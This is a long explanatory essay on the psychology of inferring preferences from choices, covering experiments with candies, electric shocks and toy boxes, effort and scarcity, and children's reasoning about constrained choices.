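Choosing X over two other candies should be better evidence of a preference for X than choosing it over one, and three of the measures rank the choices this way. Likelihood ranks them in the opposite order, because even someone whose favourite is X is less likely to take it when there are more bags to choose from.

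In the last row, improbability is a misleading measure of how informative the choice is. Both bags contain X, so choosing between them gives no information about X, and the two full measures keep the values they had before the choice. Yet this choice is exactly as improbable as taking X and leaving A. It is also more improbable than taking X with A and leaving B, even though that choice gives at least weak evidence about X.

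### How students ranked the candies

For the 47 cards, Jern and colleagues replaced the two possible utilities with a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so in the model people like nearly every candy. They excluded five students with very unusual rankings. The table shows how well each measure's order matched the students' average order, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relation and a negative number means the order tends to be reversed.

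| Measure | Candies | Shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Probability of being best | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Improbability | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Likelihood | −0.51 | −0.28 |

The researchers did not adjust the model to fit the rankings, and other reasonable settings for the distribution gave similar results. The journal later printed a one-page correction, *Corrigendum to “People learn other people’s preferences through inverse decision-making”* (2018), which is worth checking before reusing the paper's figures.

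Likelihood did so badly because it is highest when there is only one bag, which everyone takes. Improbability did much better because the conditions that make a choice improbable, such as more bags or fuller ones, often also make it hard to explain unless the person likes X. The students gave their highest ranking to the most improbable card, on which the person took X and left a bag of four other candies.

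For candies, the most improbable choice was the most informative one in the set. The other cards show that its improbability alone does not explain this. In this table, a rank of 47 would mean the strongest evidence, and the model estimates X's utility at 4.00 before any choice.

| Choice | Chance of this choice | Expected utility of X | Students' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, leaving one bag of A, B, C and D | 1 in 1,556 | 5.73 | 44.4 |
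| X, leaving A, B, C and D in separate bags | 1 in 5 | 5.16 | 42.3 |
| X, leaving A, B and C in separate bags | 1 in 4 | 5.05 | 40.6 |
| X, leaving one bag of A and B | 1 in 11 | 5.16 | 37.8 |
| X with A, B and C, leaving D | almost certain | 4.00 | 12.6 |
| X with A, leaving X with B, X with C and X with D | 1 in 4 | 4.00 | 10.5 |
| X, with no other bag | certain | 4.00 | 6.3 |

Two of these choices have the same 1 in 4 chance, but their average ranks are 40.6 and 10.5. When each bag holds one candy, someone whose favourite is X chooses the bag with X 62% of the time, compared with 25% for people in general. When all four bags contain X, both choose any given bag 25% of the time. An improbable choice is therefore evidence of a preference only if people with that preference are more likely than others to make it.

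Even then, making a choice less probable brings diminishing returns. Before any choice, the model gives X a 20% probability of being the favourite among five candies. Taking X when each candy is in its own bag raises this to 55%. Taking X and leaving a bag of the other four is about 300 times less probable, but raises it only to 90%. The students also ranked taking X from the five separate bags above taking X and leaving a bag of two, although the latter is about half as probable and the model's expected utility is the same for both.

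In the model, a card with only one bag and a card with X in every bag are equally uninformative about X. The students put both kinds at the bottom, but ranked the cards with only one bag lower. Jern and colleagues suggest that these cards stood out because the person had obviously made no choice. When X was in every bag, she did make a choice, and a student had to notice that it couldn't have depended on X.

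### Why shocks are harder

When the options are electric shocks, the improbable choice is to take more of them. Nearly anyone would take one shock to avoid four, so that choice reveals almost nothing about a person's preferences. Taking four shocks, including X, when one was available has a probability of about 1 in 1,550.

That choice gives X the highest expected utility of all 47 cards, since she presumably finds all four shocks fairly mild. But it is poor evidence that she minds X least, because she took three other shocks with it. It raises the probability that X is the most tolerable of the five only from 20% to 25%, whereas taking X from five single shocks, a 1 in 5 choice, raises it to 55%.

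The students gave their highest average rank, 43.1, to this 1 in 5 choice. The card for the person who took four shocks instead of one averaged 28.5, behind 17 others, and students disagreed about it more than about any other card. Much of the disagreement probably came from the question, since "tolerates X" can mean, as described earlier, either that X is bearable or only that X is less painful than the rest.

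An analysis of individual rankings supports this. The rankings of 10 students closely followed expected utility, and those of another 13 closely followed the probability of being best. Six more students had rankings that were similar to one another but that neither measure predicted well, and the remaining 10 did not fall into any sizeable group. For candies, the ambiguity hardly matters because the two measures order the cards almost identically.

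Some students also seem to have found it hard to reason about unpleasant options. They gave an average rank of 23.5 to the person who took one shock rather than four, well above the cards on which every option included X, although both are almost completely uninformative under the model.

Single choices among separate items are also limited in what they can show, because a person can like something best without liking it a great deal. Bavard, Stuchlý and colleagues (2024) point out in *Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* that choices show the direction of a preference but little about its strength, and that faster decisions suggest stronger preferences. Giving up several candies for one is another sign of a strong preference, because it shows roughly how much the person would trade for it.

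### Could a checklist do as well?

The students might have ranked the cards without thinking about how people choose, for example by counting the other candies in the chosen bag or checking whether it was the only bag with X. Jones and Davis's principle about non-common effects is a rule of this kind. A theory built from such rules is called feature-based because it goes directly from features of the choice to a conclusion about preference.

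To test this alternative, Jern and colleagues listed ten features, including the number of candies chosen, the number left behind, the number of bags left behind and whether X was in every bag. They then used regression to find the weights that best reproduced the students' rankings.

Even with all ten features and weights chosen to suit the data, the checklist could not match inverse decision-making for candies, though it needed only two features to outperform it for shocks. The researchers also fitted the checklist to some of the cards and tested it on the others, repeating this 500 times with different cards. On the new cards, its average correlation with the students' rankings was 0.77 for candies and 0.69 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for inverse decision-making.

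Those results make the checklist look weaker than it is, because regression with many features and few cards tends to fit noise. When the regression penalised large weights, the checklist reached 0.85 for candies and 0.88 for shocks. Inverse decision-making still had a clear advantage for candies, but almost none for shocks.

The results for individual students differ in the same way. No combination of the ten features could match inverse decision-making for 13 of the 41 students who ranked candies. A single feature did better than inverse decision-making for 21 of the 39 who ranked shocks.

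That is a majority, but the comparison favoured the checklist. The researchers picked the best of ten features for each student after seeing that student's ranking, and five different features were each best for at least one of the 21. They also compared the features only with expected utility, which is the wrong measure for students who were judging whether X was the most tolerable shock. In the 2011 analysis, matching the better measure for a group of 12 such students took an average of almost four features. Even so, another nine students in that analysis were using something closer to a checklist, since simple feature-based models described all of their rankings better than either full measure did.

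In 2011 Jern and colleagues concluded that the feature-based approach was psychologically implausible because it needed so many features. By 2017 they wrote only that their analyses "do not discredit the feature-based approach". The later conclusion fits the evidence better. Still, inverse decision-making explains why particular features matter, and why some matter in opposite directions for candies and shocks, whereas the feature-based approach relies on a list that the researchers had to think up themselves.

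*A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* cites these experiments as validating the model of children's inferences in more complex settings with adults. This description fits the candy results but somewhat overstates the shock results. More recent support comes from *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), in which people predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had set in advance. A Bayesian model with continuous preferences described these predictions better than non-Bayesian models or models that sorted agents into a few types.

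### Newtson's unexplained result

Inverse decision-making also explains why observers gave more weight to what a person gained by babysitting than to what the person gave up, a result that puzzled Newtson in 1974.

Jern and colleagues replaced the evening plans with bags of candy and recruited 160 people online, 20 for each of eight comparisons. Six comparisons came from Newtson. The two new ones varied whether the rejected candies were in one bag or several, and whether the person had chosen candy X once or three times. In the puzzling case, Lee took a bag of X and A and left two bags, one with B and C and the other with D and E. Rachel took X and left two bags with one candy each. Participants said whether Lee or Rachel liked X more.

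If the observer knows nothing about how much the chooser values each candy, every bag on offer has a 1 in 3 chance of being chosen, so the two choices are equally improbable and improbability alone cannot favour either person. The difference comes from how much each choice depends on X. Rachel's bag holds only X, and if X is worth as much to her as any candy could be, neither of the other bags can be better. Lee may love X just as much and still prefer B and C together to X and A, for instance if he doesn't care for A.

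The effect is small. With the utilities of 1 and 2 from the earlier example, someone who values X at 2 makes Rachel's choice 46% of the time and Lee's 45%. The probability that the person values X at 2 therefore rises from 40% to about 56% for Rachel and 54% for Lee. An observer who knew exactly what the other candies were worth could find no difference, as in the earlier calculation for Newtson's babysitters.

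Participants favoured the predicted person in all eight comparisons, including the puzzling case, but the evidence for that case is weaker than for most of the others. Its one-tailed test gave p = 0.010, whereas p was below 0.001 for six of the other seven comparisons. Newtson's earlier finding of a difference in the same direction adds some support.

Jern and Kemp also ran the eight comparisons with electric shocks and 320 new participants. The model predicted that most of the judgements would reverse, since accepting an extra shock suggests tolerance while accepting an extra candy suggests very little. Four of the eight differences were statistically significant, and three of the other four were in the predicted direction. Participants' ratings varied more than they had for candies. Choices between unpleasant things may be harder to interpret, or electric shocks may be unfamiliar. Jern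 and Kemp suggest chores would be a better test.

### When a choice is too improbable

A very improbable choice may be a mistake. *Social cognition*, a chapter in Jern's online textbook, describes Jules, who takes one peach instead of an apple, an orange and a banana together. If every fruit is worth one unit to her, she would choose the peach 12% of the time, and if peaches are worth four, she would choose it 73% of the time. The likelihood ratio in favour of the stronger taste for peaches is about 6. But the chapter warns that Jules may have made a mistake, or had one of countless other reasons for wanting one fruit instead of three.

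Mistakes matter most for the most extreme choices. Suppose one person in a hundred picks a bag without looking. Such a person takes X and leaves the bag of four candies half the time, which makes this choice about nine times as common as it would be without carelessness. Most people who make it are now careless, so it raises the probability that X is the person's favourite from 20% to only about 28%, when it would otherwise raise it to 90%. The same carelessness hardly changes the evidence from someone taking X from four separate bags. That choice, which has a 1 in 4 chance, still raises the probability to about 50%, so it is now better evidence than the far less probable one.

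The students apparently assumed that the person on the card had looked and meant to take that bag. This was reasonable because the instructions asked about preferences, but an observer outside the experiment would need some reason to believe it. Seeing the person make the same choice again would help, because someone who picks carelessly is unlikely to repeat an extreme choice.

Observers also need to know how the items in a bag affect one another's value. Jern and colleagues assumed that utilities add up, but they point out that a Blu-ray disc is worth little without a player. If someone takes a bag containing a disc, a player and X, the disc and player together may completely explain the choice.

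The cards also covered only some of the ways a choice can be improbable. They varied how many bags the person left and how much was in them, but they did not vary effort or show that most people dislike X. No two bags on a card were identical, so the cards could not show whether scarcity matters. Squirrel's box, by contrast, held 31 flowers that he had no obvious reason to tell apart. Jern and colleagues used duplicates only in a third experiment. Whether 31 identical flowers should count as 31 alternatives or one depends on how the chooser looks for a toy.

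## Why scarcity should matter to someone who is looking: effort and duplicates, 2015 to 2020

Squirrel looked into the box of mostly flowers before he took his five discs, so he could have chosen either kind of toy. Why, then, should his choice be stronger evidence that he prefers discs if the box held 31 identical flowers than if it held only one?

The objection is a problem for both explanations of the children's answers. *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* treats drawing five discs from a box of mostly flowers as a violation of random sampling, but such a violation is unremarkable when the person isn't sampling at random. Even Xu and Denison's 11-month-olds took into account whether a person could see into the box. Lucas and colleagues' model predicts an effect of the base rate because it treats each of the 38 toys as a separate option, but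 it is hard to see why Squirrel should care which of 31 identical flowers he gets.

As explained earlier, if the options are the two kinds of toy, each disc has a likelihood ratio of 1.76 whatever the base rate. An observer who reasoned this way would treat the 18% and 50% boxes alike, but the children in both the original experiment and the follow-up by Diesendruck's team treated them differently.

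Either the children made a mistake, or the extra flowers matter even to a chooser who can see them. They might matter because each flower is one more thing he could have grabbed, or because the flowers get in the way of the discs.

### The red bus and the blue bus

Counting every flower as an option leads to a puzzle that economists have known since the 1970s and that Jern and colleagues raise against their own model. A commuter can drive or take a red bus, and he does each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that runs the same route at the same times. Presumably he will still drive half the time and split his bus trips between the two colours.

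Under the Luce choice rule, however, the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the utilities of those two, so adding another option never changes them. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The commuter was equally likely to take the car or the red bus before the blue bus was added, so the rule predicts that he still will be. Since the blue bus is worth as much to him as the red one, each of the three options gets a third of his trips. His share of trips by car therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the buses differ only in color.

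An observer who uses the rule to infer preferences from choices makes the corresponding mistake. Suppose she sees the commuter drive, and wants to know whether he values driving two units above the bus or is indifferent. With one bus, the likelihood ratio in favour of a preference for driving is 1.76. With two it rises to 2.4, and with 31 buses in 31 colours it would be about 6. The company could therefore strengthen the apparent evidence that he prefers driving just by repainting its buses. Jern and colleagues accept that their model would give the wrong answer here.

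They also point to a remedy, the probit model, which can allow the hidden influences on different options to be correlated. Whatever puts the commuter off the red bus that morning can then put him off the blue one too. They tried a probit model on the 47 cards, and its correlation with the students' rankings was 0.97 for candies and 0.90 for shocks, compared with 0.98 and 0.90 for the Luce rule. These results can't answer the question about buses, because no card offered the same bag twice.

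### When a copy is another option

Whether a copy counts as another option depends on why people's choices vary. This question arises for flowers, buses and, in more recent work, near-identical answers from language models.

The Luce rule treats the hidden influences on a choice as separate for each option, but duplicates can share some of them. Jern and colleagues mention that calories and a wish for variety might sway a choice between candies, and either would apply equally to every copy of the same candy. Other influences apply to a single object, such as a flower that lies nearest to the chooser's hand or happens to catch her eye. Thirty-one flowers of the same kind are therefore one option if she thinks only about kinds, but 31 options if she grabs whatever catches her eye.

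Many people probably do some of each. Economists can represent this with a model called the nested logit, in which a group of n identical items, each with utility u, attracts the chooser with a total weight of

n^λ × exp(u)

The exponent λ ranges from 0, where copies add nothing, to 1, where every copy counts in full, as in the model of Lucas and colleagues. At 0.5, 31 flowers attract the chooser about 5.6 times as strongly as one flower. The table gives the formula's results for a box of seven discs and 31 flowers. The disc-lover values a disc two units above a flower, and each pick is from a full box.

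| How far copies count | Indifferent person takes a disc | Disc-lover takes a disc | Ratio, one disc | Ratio, five discs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (λ = 0) | 50% | 88% | 1.76 | 17 |
| Partly (λ = 0.5) | 32% | 78% | 2.42 | about 80 |
| In full (λ = 1) | 18% | 63% | 3.39 | about 450 |

When the box holds equal numbers of discs and flowers, n^λ is the same for both kinds and cancels out, so the ratio for one disc is 1.76 for any λ. Children who draw a stronger conclusion from the 18% box are therefore responding as if λ were above zero. To respond this way, they only need to expect that a Squirrel with no preference would sometimes just grab a toy. They don't have to imagine Squirrel weighing up each flower in turn.

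### Repeated candies and repeated choices

Adults also seem to respond to copies. The evidence comes from a third experiment by Jern and colleagues, although they designed it to find out whether people expect others always to take what they like best.

Thirty participants, recruited online, each looked at eight pairs of choices. For each pair, they rated which of two people liked candy X more on a seven-point scale, where the midpoint meant the evidence was equal. Some pairs differed only in how many times a person had made the same choice. Other pairs included choices in which the same candy appeared in more than one bag.

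If people always take the candy they value most, and nothing hidden affects them, these differences are irrelevant. Someone who likes X better than A will take X every time, whether there is one bag of A or several, so this rule predicts a verdict of "equal" for all eight pairs. The Luce rule favours one person in each pair, and on average participants favoured that same person in all eight pairs (one-tailed p = 0.033 for one pair and p < 0.001 for the other seven).

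Repeated choices apparently matter to participants because they think a person who prefers X might still take something else now and then, so they learn something new when the person takes X again. They would probably not think this about every choice. Jern and colleagues remark that nobody would expect a person to sometimes take $10 over $20, so an observer would learn little from seeing someone take the $20 five times.

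The result for copies is more surprising. Jern and colleagues had left duplicates out of their 47 cards because they considered a choice between X, A and another A "not meaningfully different" from a choice between X and A. Yet their participants seem to have found a difference. Perhaps they thought the chooser might have grabbed either A, or they may have just counted the rejected bags, as the checklist described earlier does, without considering how anyone chooses. The design may also have encouraged them to find differences, because everyone saw all eight pairs, and a person who has to compare two nearly identical pictures may assume that the one difference is important.

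The experiment also does not show how choosers behave, because it studied only observers. The participants made the red-bus mistake if real people decide which kind of candy they want and then take any bag of it, but they were right if real people often take whatever is closest. A researcher could test this by offering people two kinds of candy they value equally, varying the number of bags of each kind, and recording what they take.

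### Reward minus cost

The flowers may also matter because they make a disc harder to find. When most of the toys in the box are flowers, a person who wants a flower can take the first toy she touches, but a person who wants a disc has to search. If a person takes a disc anyway, she evidently wanted it enough to search for it. This reply doesn't require the observer to count identical flowers as separate options.

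The reply applies what psychologists call the naive utility calculus. According to *The Naïve Utility Calculus* (Jara-Ettinger, 2016), people make sense of one another by assuming that everyone tries to maximize reward relative to cost. In the simplest version, the utility of an action is its reward minus its cost. The reward is how much the person values what she gets, and the cost is what she has to put in, such as time or exertion. An observer who can estimate an action's cost can infer how large the reward must have been.

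Suppose an apple is next to a woman and a banana is across the room, and walking to the banana would reduce her utility by three units. Before she chooses, an observer thinks the banana might be worth four units less to her than the apple, two less, the same, two more or four more. If all five are equally likely, there is a 40% chance that she prefers the banana and a 40% chance that she prefers the apple. The table shows what the observer should believe after she chooses, calculated with the Luce rule.

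| Where the banana is | If she takes the banana, chance that she prefers bananas | If she takes the apple, chance that she prefers apples |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the apple | 75% | 75% |
| Across the room | 95% | 51% |

A person who takes a nearby apple over a banana across the room reveals little about her preference. She may like apples, she may not care, or she may want the banana but not enough to get up. There is still a 25% chance that she prefers bananas. If she crosses the room for the banana, she almost certainly prefers it, and the walk suggests a stronger preference. The observer's average estimate is that the banana is worth 3.3 units more to her than the apple, compared with 2.2 units if the two had been side by side.

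### The cost of a search

The same arithmetic applies to a box of toys. Suppose the toys are jumbled and the chooser has to turn them over one at a time until she has five of the kind she wants. If the box holds seven discs and 31 flowers, she will handle about 24 toys on average to collect five discs, but only about six to collect five flowers. If the box holds 19 of each, she will handle about ten toys on average for either kind. Flowers therefore take less effort to collect than discs in the 18% disc box, while both kinds take the same effort in the 50% box.

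Suppose that turning over a toy takes a quarter of a unit of effort. If each pick is from a full box, getting a disc from the 18% box then takes about 0.9 units more effort than getting a flower. An indifferent person takes a disc 29% of the time and the disc-lover takes one 75% of the time, a ratio of 2.6. For five discs the ratio is about 120, compared with 17 for five discs from the 50% box. Scarcity matters again, although the chooser in this calculation picks between two kinds of toy and not among 38 separate ones.

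The calculation also helps explain why toddlers inferred nothing when an adult took five toys of the common kind. If the two kinds were equally easy to get, the toddlers missed evidence with a ratio of 17. But if searching takes effort, an adult with no preference takes the common kind 71% of the time, and the ratio for five such choices falls to about 4, which is barely more than no evidence by the rule of thumb mentioned earlier.

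If turning over a toy takes no effort, however, the ratio for one disc goes back to 1.76 in both boxes. The children also may not have seen Squirrel make any extra effort. If he found his discs as quickly among the flowers as in the other boxes, they would have had to imagine the extra searching.

The position of the toys matters as well as their number. If the seven discs lay on top of the flowers, someone who grabbed whatever was closest would pick up discs, so taking five of them would reveal very little about preference.

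### One kind of reasoning or two?

Outside a box, too, scarce things tend to be far away. If someone scatters seven discs and 31 flowers at random over a large lawn, a person standing on it will on average be about twice as far from the nearest disc as from the nearest flower. So an observer who considers only how far people walk will often reach the same conclusion as one who considers only how rare their choices are.

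That overlap suggests that people may not need separate ways of reasoning about distance and rarity. Earlier researchers had explained separately how observers learn from a person's path and how they learn from uncommon choices. In *Sensitivity to the Sampling Process Emerges From the Principle of Efficiency*, Jara-Ettinger, Sun and colleagues (2018) proposed that both inferences follow from the assumption that people act efficiently. An efficient person passes over things that are easy to get for a rarer one only if the rarer one is worth more to her.

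In the conference version, *The Naïve Utility Calculus unifies spatial and statistical routes to preference* (2016), adults inferred an agent's preferences from spatial and statistical information together. A model built on the assumption that agents maximize utility predicted their answers more accurately than a set of plausible alternatives did. The 2018 paper adds a harder comparison with dual-system models, which handle the two kinds of information separately. The researchers fitted the dual-system models to the participants' judgments, which should have given those models an advantage, but the utility-maximization model still predicted the judgments better.

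This is good evidence that adults can treat scarcity as a matter of effort. It doesn't show that the preschoolers with Squirrel did so, and Jara-Ettinger and colleagues limit their conclusion to adults. A model can also outperform the alternatives researchers test it against and still be an incorrect account of what people do.

A direct test for children would be to lay all 38 toys out in the open, equally easy to reach, so that searching would take almost no effort. If the children still drew a stronger conclusion from five discs among 31 flowers than from five among 19, effort could not be the reason, and they would have to be counting single toys or noticing that the five didn't match the rest. If the difference disappeared, that would favour the effort explanation. None of the toy-box experiments described earlier made this comparison.

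### Children and infants weigh effort

Children take effort into account when researchers make it visible. In 2015, Gweon, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested five- and six-year-olds in *Children’s understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*. The children could use what they knew about agents' preferences to work out which agent was less able to do something, and could also infer preferences from abilities.

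An example shows why this takes more than a rule such as "people like what they take". Suppose cookies are on a high shelf and crackers on a low one, and two people each take crackers. One likes cookies two units more than crackers, and the other has no preference. An observer wants to know whether each person is a poor climber, for whom having to reach the high shelf lowers a snack's value by four units, or a good one, for whom it makes no difference. The cookie-lover is about 7.4 times as likely to take crackers if she is a poor climber than if she is a good one, because a good climber with her tastes would usually take the cookies. The indifferent person is only about twice as likely to. The observer therefore learns more about climbing ability from the person who passed up her preferred snack, even though both made the same choice.

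Sensitivity to effort appears much earlier than this. In 2017, psychologists showed 10-month-olds an animated figure that reached two goals equally often but made more effort for one of them. In one version, it jumped a low barrier for the first goal but refused a medium one, then jumped a medium barrier for the second goal but refused a high one. Afterwards, the figure could go to either goal without a barrier. The infants looked longer when it went to the goal it had made less effort to reach, which suggests they had expected it to choose the other.

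Refusals were as useful to the infants as jumps. If the figure jumped one barrier but refused a higher one, the goal was worth the effort of the first but not the second, which places its value between two limits. The figure had reached both goals equally often, so the infants can't have been going by frequency. Results were similar when the researchers varied the steepness of a slope or the width of a gap, so the infants weren't relying on height alone. However, the experiment had one object of each kind, so it shows that infants could learn from the effort of a search, not that they do so when toys are scarce.

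### What the effort meant to the person who made it

An observer can misjudge a person's preference by assuming that she knew how much effort her choice would take. A woman might put her hand into the box expecting a disc near the top and find one only after a long search. Her decision to begin shows that she thought a disc was worth a short search. Her decision to keep going is better evidence of how much she wanted one, because by then she knew that discs were hard to find. Jara-Ettinger, Floyd and colleagues, in *Children understand that agents maximize expected utilities*, report that children distinguish expected rewards and costs from actual ones, and understand that people act on what they expect.

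People also differ in how much effort they spend when nothing is at stake. Ongchoco and Jara-Ettinger, in *Beyond rationality* (2020), point out that people often move inefficiently and that moods and personal quirks affect their movements. They suggest that observers allow for this by judging each person's efficiency against that person's own baseline. A man who paces the room while he talks on the phone may end up next to the banana and take it. The walk took no extra effort, so an observer who has been watching him pace should put the chance that he prefers bananas at 75%, the same as if the apple had been lying beside the banana.

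## When there was nothing else to choose: children and constraint, 2015 to 2026

In most of the toy-box experiments, children watched someone take five toys, usually with another kind of toy within reach. Outside the laboratory, we often see someone choose only once, and something may have constrained the choice. Pesowski, Denison and Friedman tested children on both problems in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, with short stories about a character who took a worse toy instead of a better one.

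### One choice of a worse toy

Few people would prefer the worse toy, so a child needs evidence before concluding that the character does. Suppose one person in ten would prefer it. As with the stranger who took the broccoli, the probability that the character prefers it rises from 10% to about 45% if she takes it freely, and stays at 10% if she could not have taken the better toy. If the two toys were equally attractive, the same choice would raise the probability from 50% to 64% if it was free and leave it at 50% if it wasn't. That gap of 14 points is harder to detect in children's answers than the gap of about 35 points when one toy is worse.

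In the first experiment, seeing the character take the worse toy just once made three- and four-year-olds more likely to think she preferred it. This is better evidence about single choices than the experiments with Squirrel, because Squirrel always took at least five toys.

The second experiment added a physical obstacle. From age five, children were less likely to infer a preference for the worse toy when the obstacle limited what the character could do. (The abstract has this the wrong way round because of a stray "avoid", but the title and later accounts of the study agree that the obstacle made children more cautious.)

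Three- and four-year-olds thus seem able to learn from a single choice before they can allow for an obstacle. Yet children of the same ages had learned little about Squirrel's tastes when his box held only discs. Perhaps a lack of alternatives is easier to understand than an obstacle. A child looking at a box of discs can see that there is nothing else for Squirrel to take. When a better toy is out of reach, the child has to notice it and remember that the character couldn't get it.

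The third experiment compared physical obstacles with two other constraints, ownership and lack of knowledge. A person will take the worse toy whatever her taste if she can't reach the better one, isn't allowed to take it because it is someone else's, or doesn't know that it exists. The likelihood ratio is 1 in each case, so someone with a general idea of constraint should treat all three alike, but neither children nor adults did. Children of five and six allowed for physical obstacles and ownership but had difficulty with lack of knowledge. Adults allowed for physical obstacles and lack of knowledge but not for ownership.

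The children's respect for ownership fits other results from the same laboratory. In *Children use ownership to understand actions and preferences*, Pesowski (2019) found that four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, predicted that people would respect ownership. Five-year-olds predicted this even when a person preferred someone else's property. A child who expects people to leave other people's things alone, even when they prefer them, can see why taking one's own toy reveals little about which toy one prefers.

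It is less clear why adults ignored ownership. They may have thought that a character who badly wanted the better toy would have asked to borrow it. On that view, ownership makes a toy harder to get but not impossible, so taking the worse toy is still weak evidence of a preference.

The children's difficulty with lack of knowledge is surprising, because infants of 6 and 12 months had apparently taken into account which objects an agent could see. But the infants only had to look equally long at both outcomes, which showed that they had no expectation, while the older children had to answer a question about a character who knew less than they did.

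### Could she have done something else?

To understand that a constrained choice reveals little, a child must recognise that the person could not have done otherwise. Nichols asked children about this in a 2004 experiment in which an experimenter put his hand into a box or dropped a ball into it. Four- and five-year-olds overwhelmingly thought that the experimenter, but not the ball, could have done something else. They might have answered this way only because they knew that people act on purpose and balls don't.

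Kushnir, Wellman and Chernyak (2009), in *Preschoolers' Understanding of Freedom of Choice*, therefore compared people with other people. Twenty children aged four and five heard stories in which, for example, Mary stood on a stool. In one version she wanted to step down to the ground, and in the other to step off and float. Either way, she ended up on the ground. When Mary had wanted to step down, 75% of the children said she could have stayed on the stool instead. When she had wanted to float, 85% said she could not have floated.

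Another 20 children did the drawing themselves. In one trial the experimenter held the paper still and asked the child to draw a dot, and in another the experimenter held the child's hand still and asked for a line. Both attempts produced a dot. When asked afterwards whether they could have drawn a line, 80% said yes about the trial where their hand was free and 15% said yes about the trial where it was held. Thirteen of the 20 answered correctly both times, and ten of those thirteen explained that the experimenter had been holding their hand.

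Preschoolers can evidently tell a free act from a forced one even when the result is the same. But only two of the thirteen gave a psychological explanation for the free drawing, such as "I can draw whatever I want". Six repeated or acted out how they would have drawn the line. They may have been judging what was physically possible without thinking much about how a person chooses.

Being free to choose also means being able to act against one's wishes, and children seem to accept this more as they get older. Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs*, asked 67 Chinese children aged four and six whether people can choose to hold back from what they want or to act against it. They compared the answers with those of American children in a 2015 study by Kushnir's team. In both countries, the older children believed that people had more choice.

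This belief should affect how children interpret choices. A child who thinks people always do what they want will treat any unobstructed act as a sign of desire, while one who knows people can hold back has to consider that someone may be acting like Erna, who declined the last apple out of politeness. Older children should therefore draw more cautious conclusions even when nothing prevents a different choice, although these interviews about free choice did not test that prediction.

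### Three girls and a tall shelf

By 2016, experiments had suggested that children could allow for constraints by about age five. In *How barriers become invisible*, Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024) doubted that the ability was so reliable, pointing out that earlier experimenters had unintentionally helped the children. Their earlier report, *The Role of Alternatives in Children’s Reasoning about Constrained Choices*, mentions that the out-of-reach toy in Pesowski's experiment was larger and more colourful than the one the character took. Gweon and Jara-Ettinger's five- and six-year-olds had always seen what the same character chose when she could reach everything.

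Amemiya and colleagues removed this help. They tested 133 children aged 5 to 12, most of them American, over video calls in 2020. Each child heard about three girls, Bailey, Sam and Cody, on their first day at three different schools. Each girl's teacher told her to pick one toy, so she could not decline.

In one version the girls were small and could reach only a short shelf. Cody took a circle toy from it while a triangle toy sat on a tall shelf. In the other version the circle toy was the only toy at Cody's school. Half the children heard that Bailey and Sam had been constrained in the same way as Cody, and the other half heard that Bailey and Sam could have taken either of two toys.

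The experimenter then asked whether Cody liked the circle toy more than the triangle toy, and why. An answer counted as correct only if the child declined to infer a preference and gave the constraint as the reason. The pictures showed Cody from behind, because children in a pilot study had tried to read her preference from her face. When asked which toys or shelves a girl could use, children answered correctly 99% of the time.

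The table shows the share of correct answers among children who heard only about constrained girls.

| Why the girl couldn't take the other toy | First girl | Third girl |
|---|---|---|
| On the tall shelf, all ages | 38% | 11% |
| On the tall shelf, ages 5 to 8 | 24% | 0% |
| On the tall shelf, ages 9 to 12 | 53% | 24% |
| No other toy, all ages | 27% | 27% |

Children paid less attention to the tall shelf as they heard more stories about it. They weren't just getting tired, because children who had first heard about two unconstrained girls did much better on the third story. When there was no other toy, the difference between these groups was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

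Hearing about free choices first also led to better answers than children gave to their first story about a constrained girl, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 for both kinds of constraint. Amemiya and colleagues suggest that the contrast reminded children that Cody's school could have offered her more. They acknowledge that children who had twice heard about a tall shelf with nothing on it may instead have expected the shelf to matter eventually, and so paid attention when a toy appeared there.

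The team's two reports on these children give different results for age. In the 2022 report, older children were more likely to mention the constraint, and hearing about unconstrained girls changed their judgements of preference more than it changed younger children's. In the 2024 report, which counted an answer as correct only if it had both parts, the effect did not reliably vary with age. Older children were clearly better at the task, but whether they also learned more from the contrast depends on how the researchers scored the answers.

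Some of the children who inferred a preference argued that Cody could have asked the teacher for help if she had really wanted the triangle. Amemiya and colleagues reply that Cody may have liked both toys equally and taken the easier one. Both points are right. If getting help would reduce Cody's utility by two units, the ratio is about 1.1, as it was with the disc within easy reach and the flower on the high shelf. That raises the probability of a preference only from 50% to 53%. The children had slight evidence that Cody liked the circle more, but far too little to conclude that she did.

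That excuse does not apply when the circle was the only toy. Cody had to take something, so the ratio is exactly 1, yet nearly three quarters of the children in the table did not give a correct answer. The strict scoring explains some of this, because a correct answer had to mention the absence of a toy the child had just seen. But Amemiya and colleagues found a similar pattern in judgements of preference alone. They suggest that children may look at the one toy present and assume that people like what they have.

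These results are hard to compare with those from Squirrel's box. Kushnir's team counted a group of children as drawing no conclusion if they offered the disc about as often as chance would predict. Such a group might include some children who thought Squirrel liked discs and others who thought he didn't. Amemiya's team asked each child directly. In pilot work, they had also asked which toy a character liked, and children inferred a preference there too, so the new question can't be the whole reason for the difference.

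### Choices that fit a stereotype

Children are even less likely to consider a constraint when they would have expected the choice anyway. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice*, presented in 2020, describes an experiment with 246 children aged 5 to 10. The children judged some choices that fitted a gender stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll, and others that were neutral. Most ignored the constraints and inferred a preference.

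Five- and six-year-olds ignored constraints about equally often whether or not the choice was stereotypical. Nine- and ten-year-olds were more likely to ignore them when the choice was stereotypical. Children generally paid more attention to constraints as they got older, so the stereotype seems to have partly reversed this gain in the older group. Choices that went against the stereotype did not have this effect, which suggests that children weren't simply distracted by the mention of gender.

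But a child could give these answers without overlooking the constraint. Suppose the child believes that 90% of girls prefer dolls to trucks. If a girl has only a doll to play with, her choice has a ratio of 1 and the probability that she prefers dolls stays at 90%. If she freely picks the doll over a truck, it rises to 94%. A child who reasoned perfectly from this mistaken belief would say that the girl likes dolls in either case, so the child's answers would hardly depend on the constraint.

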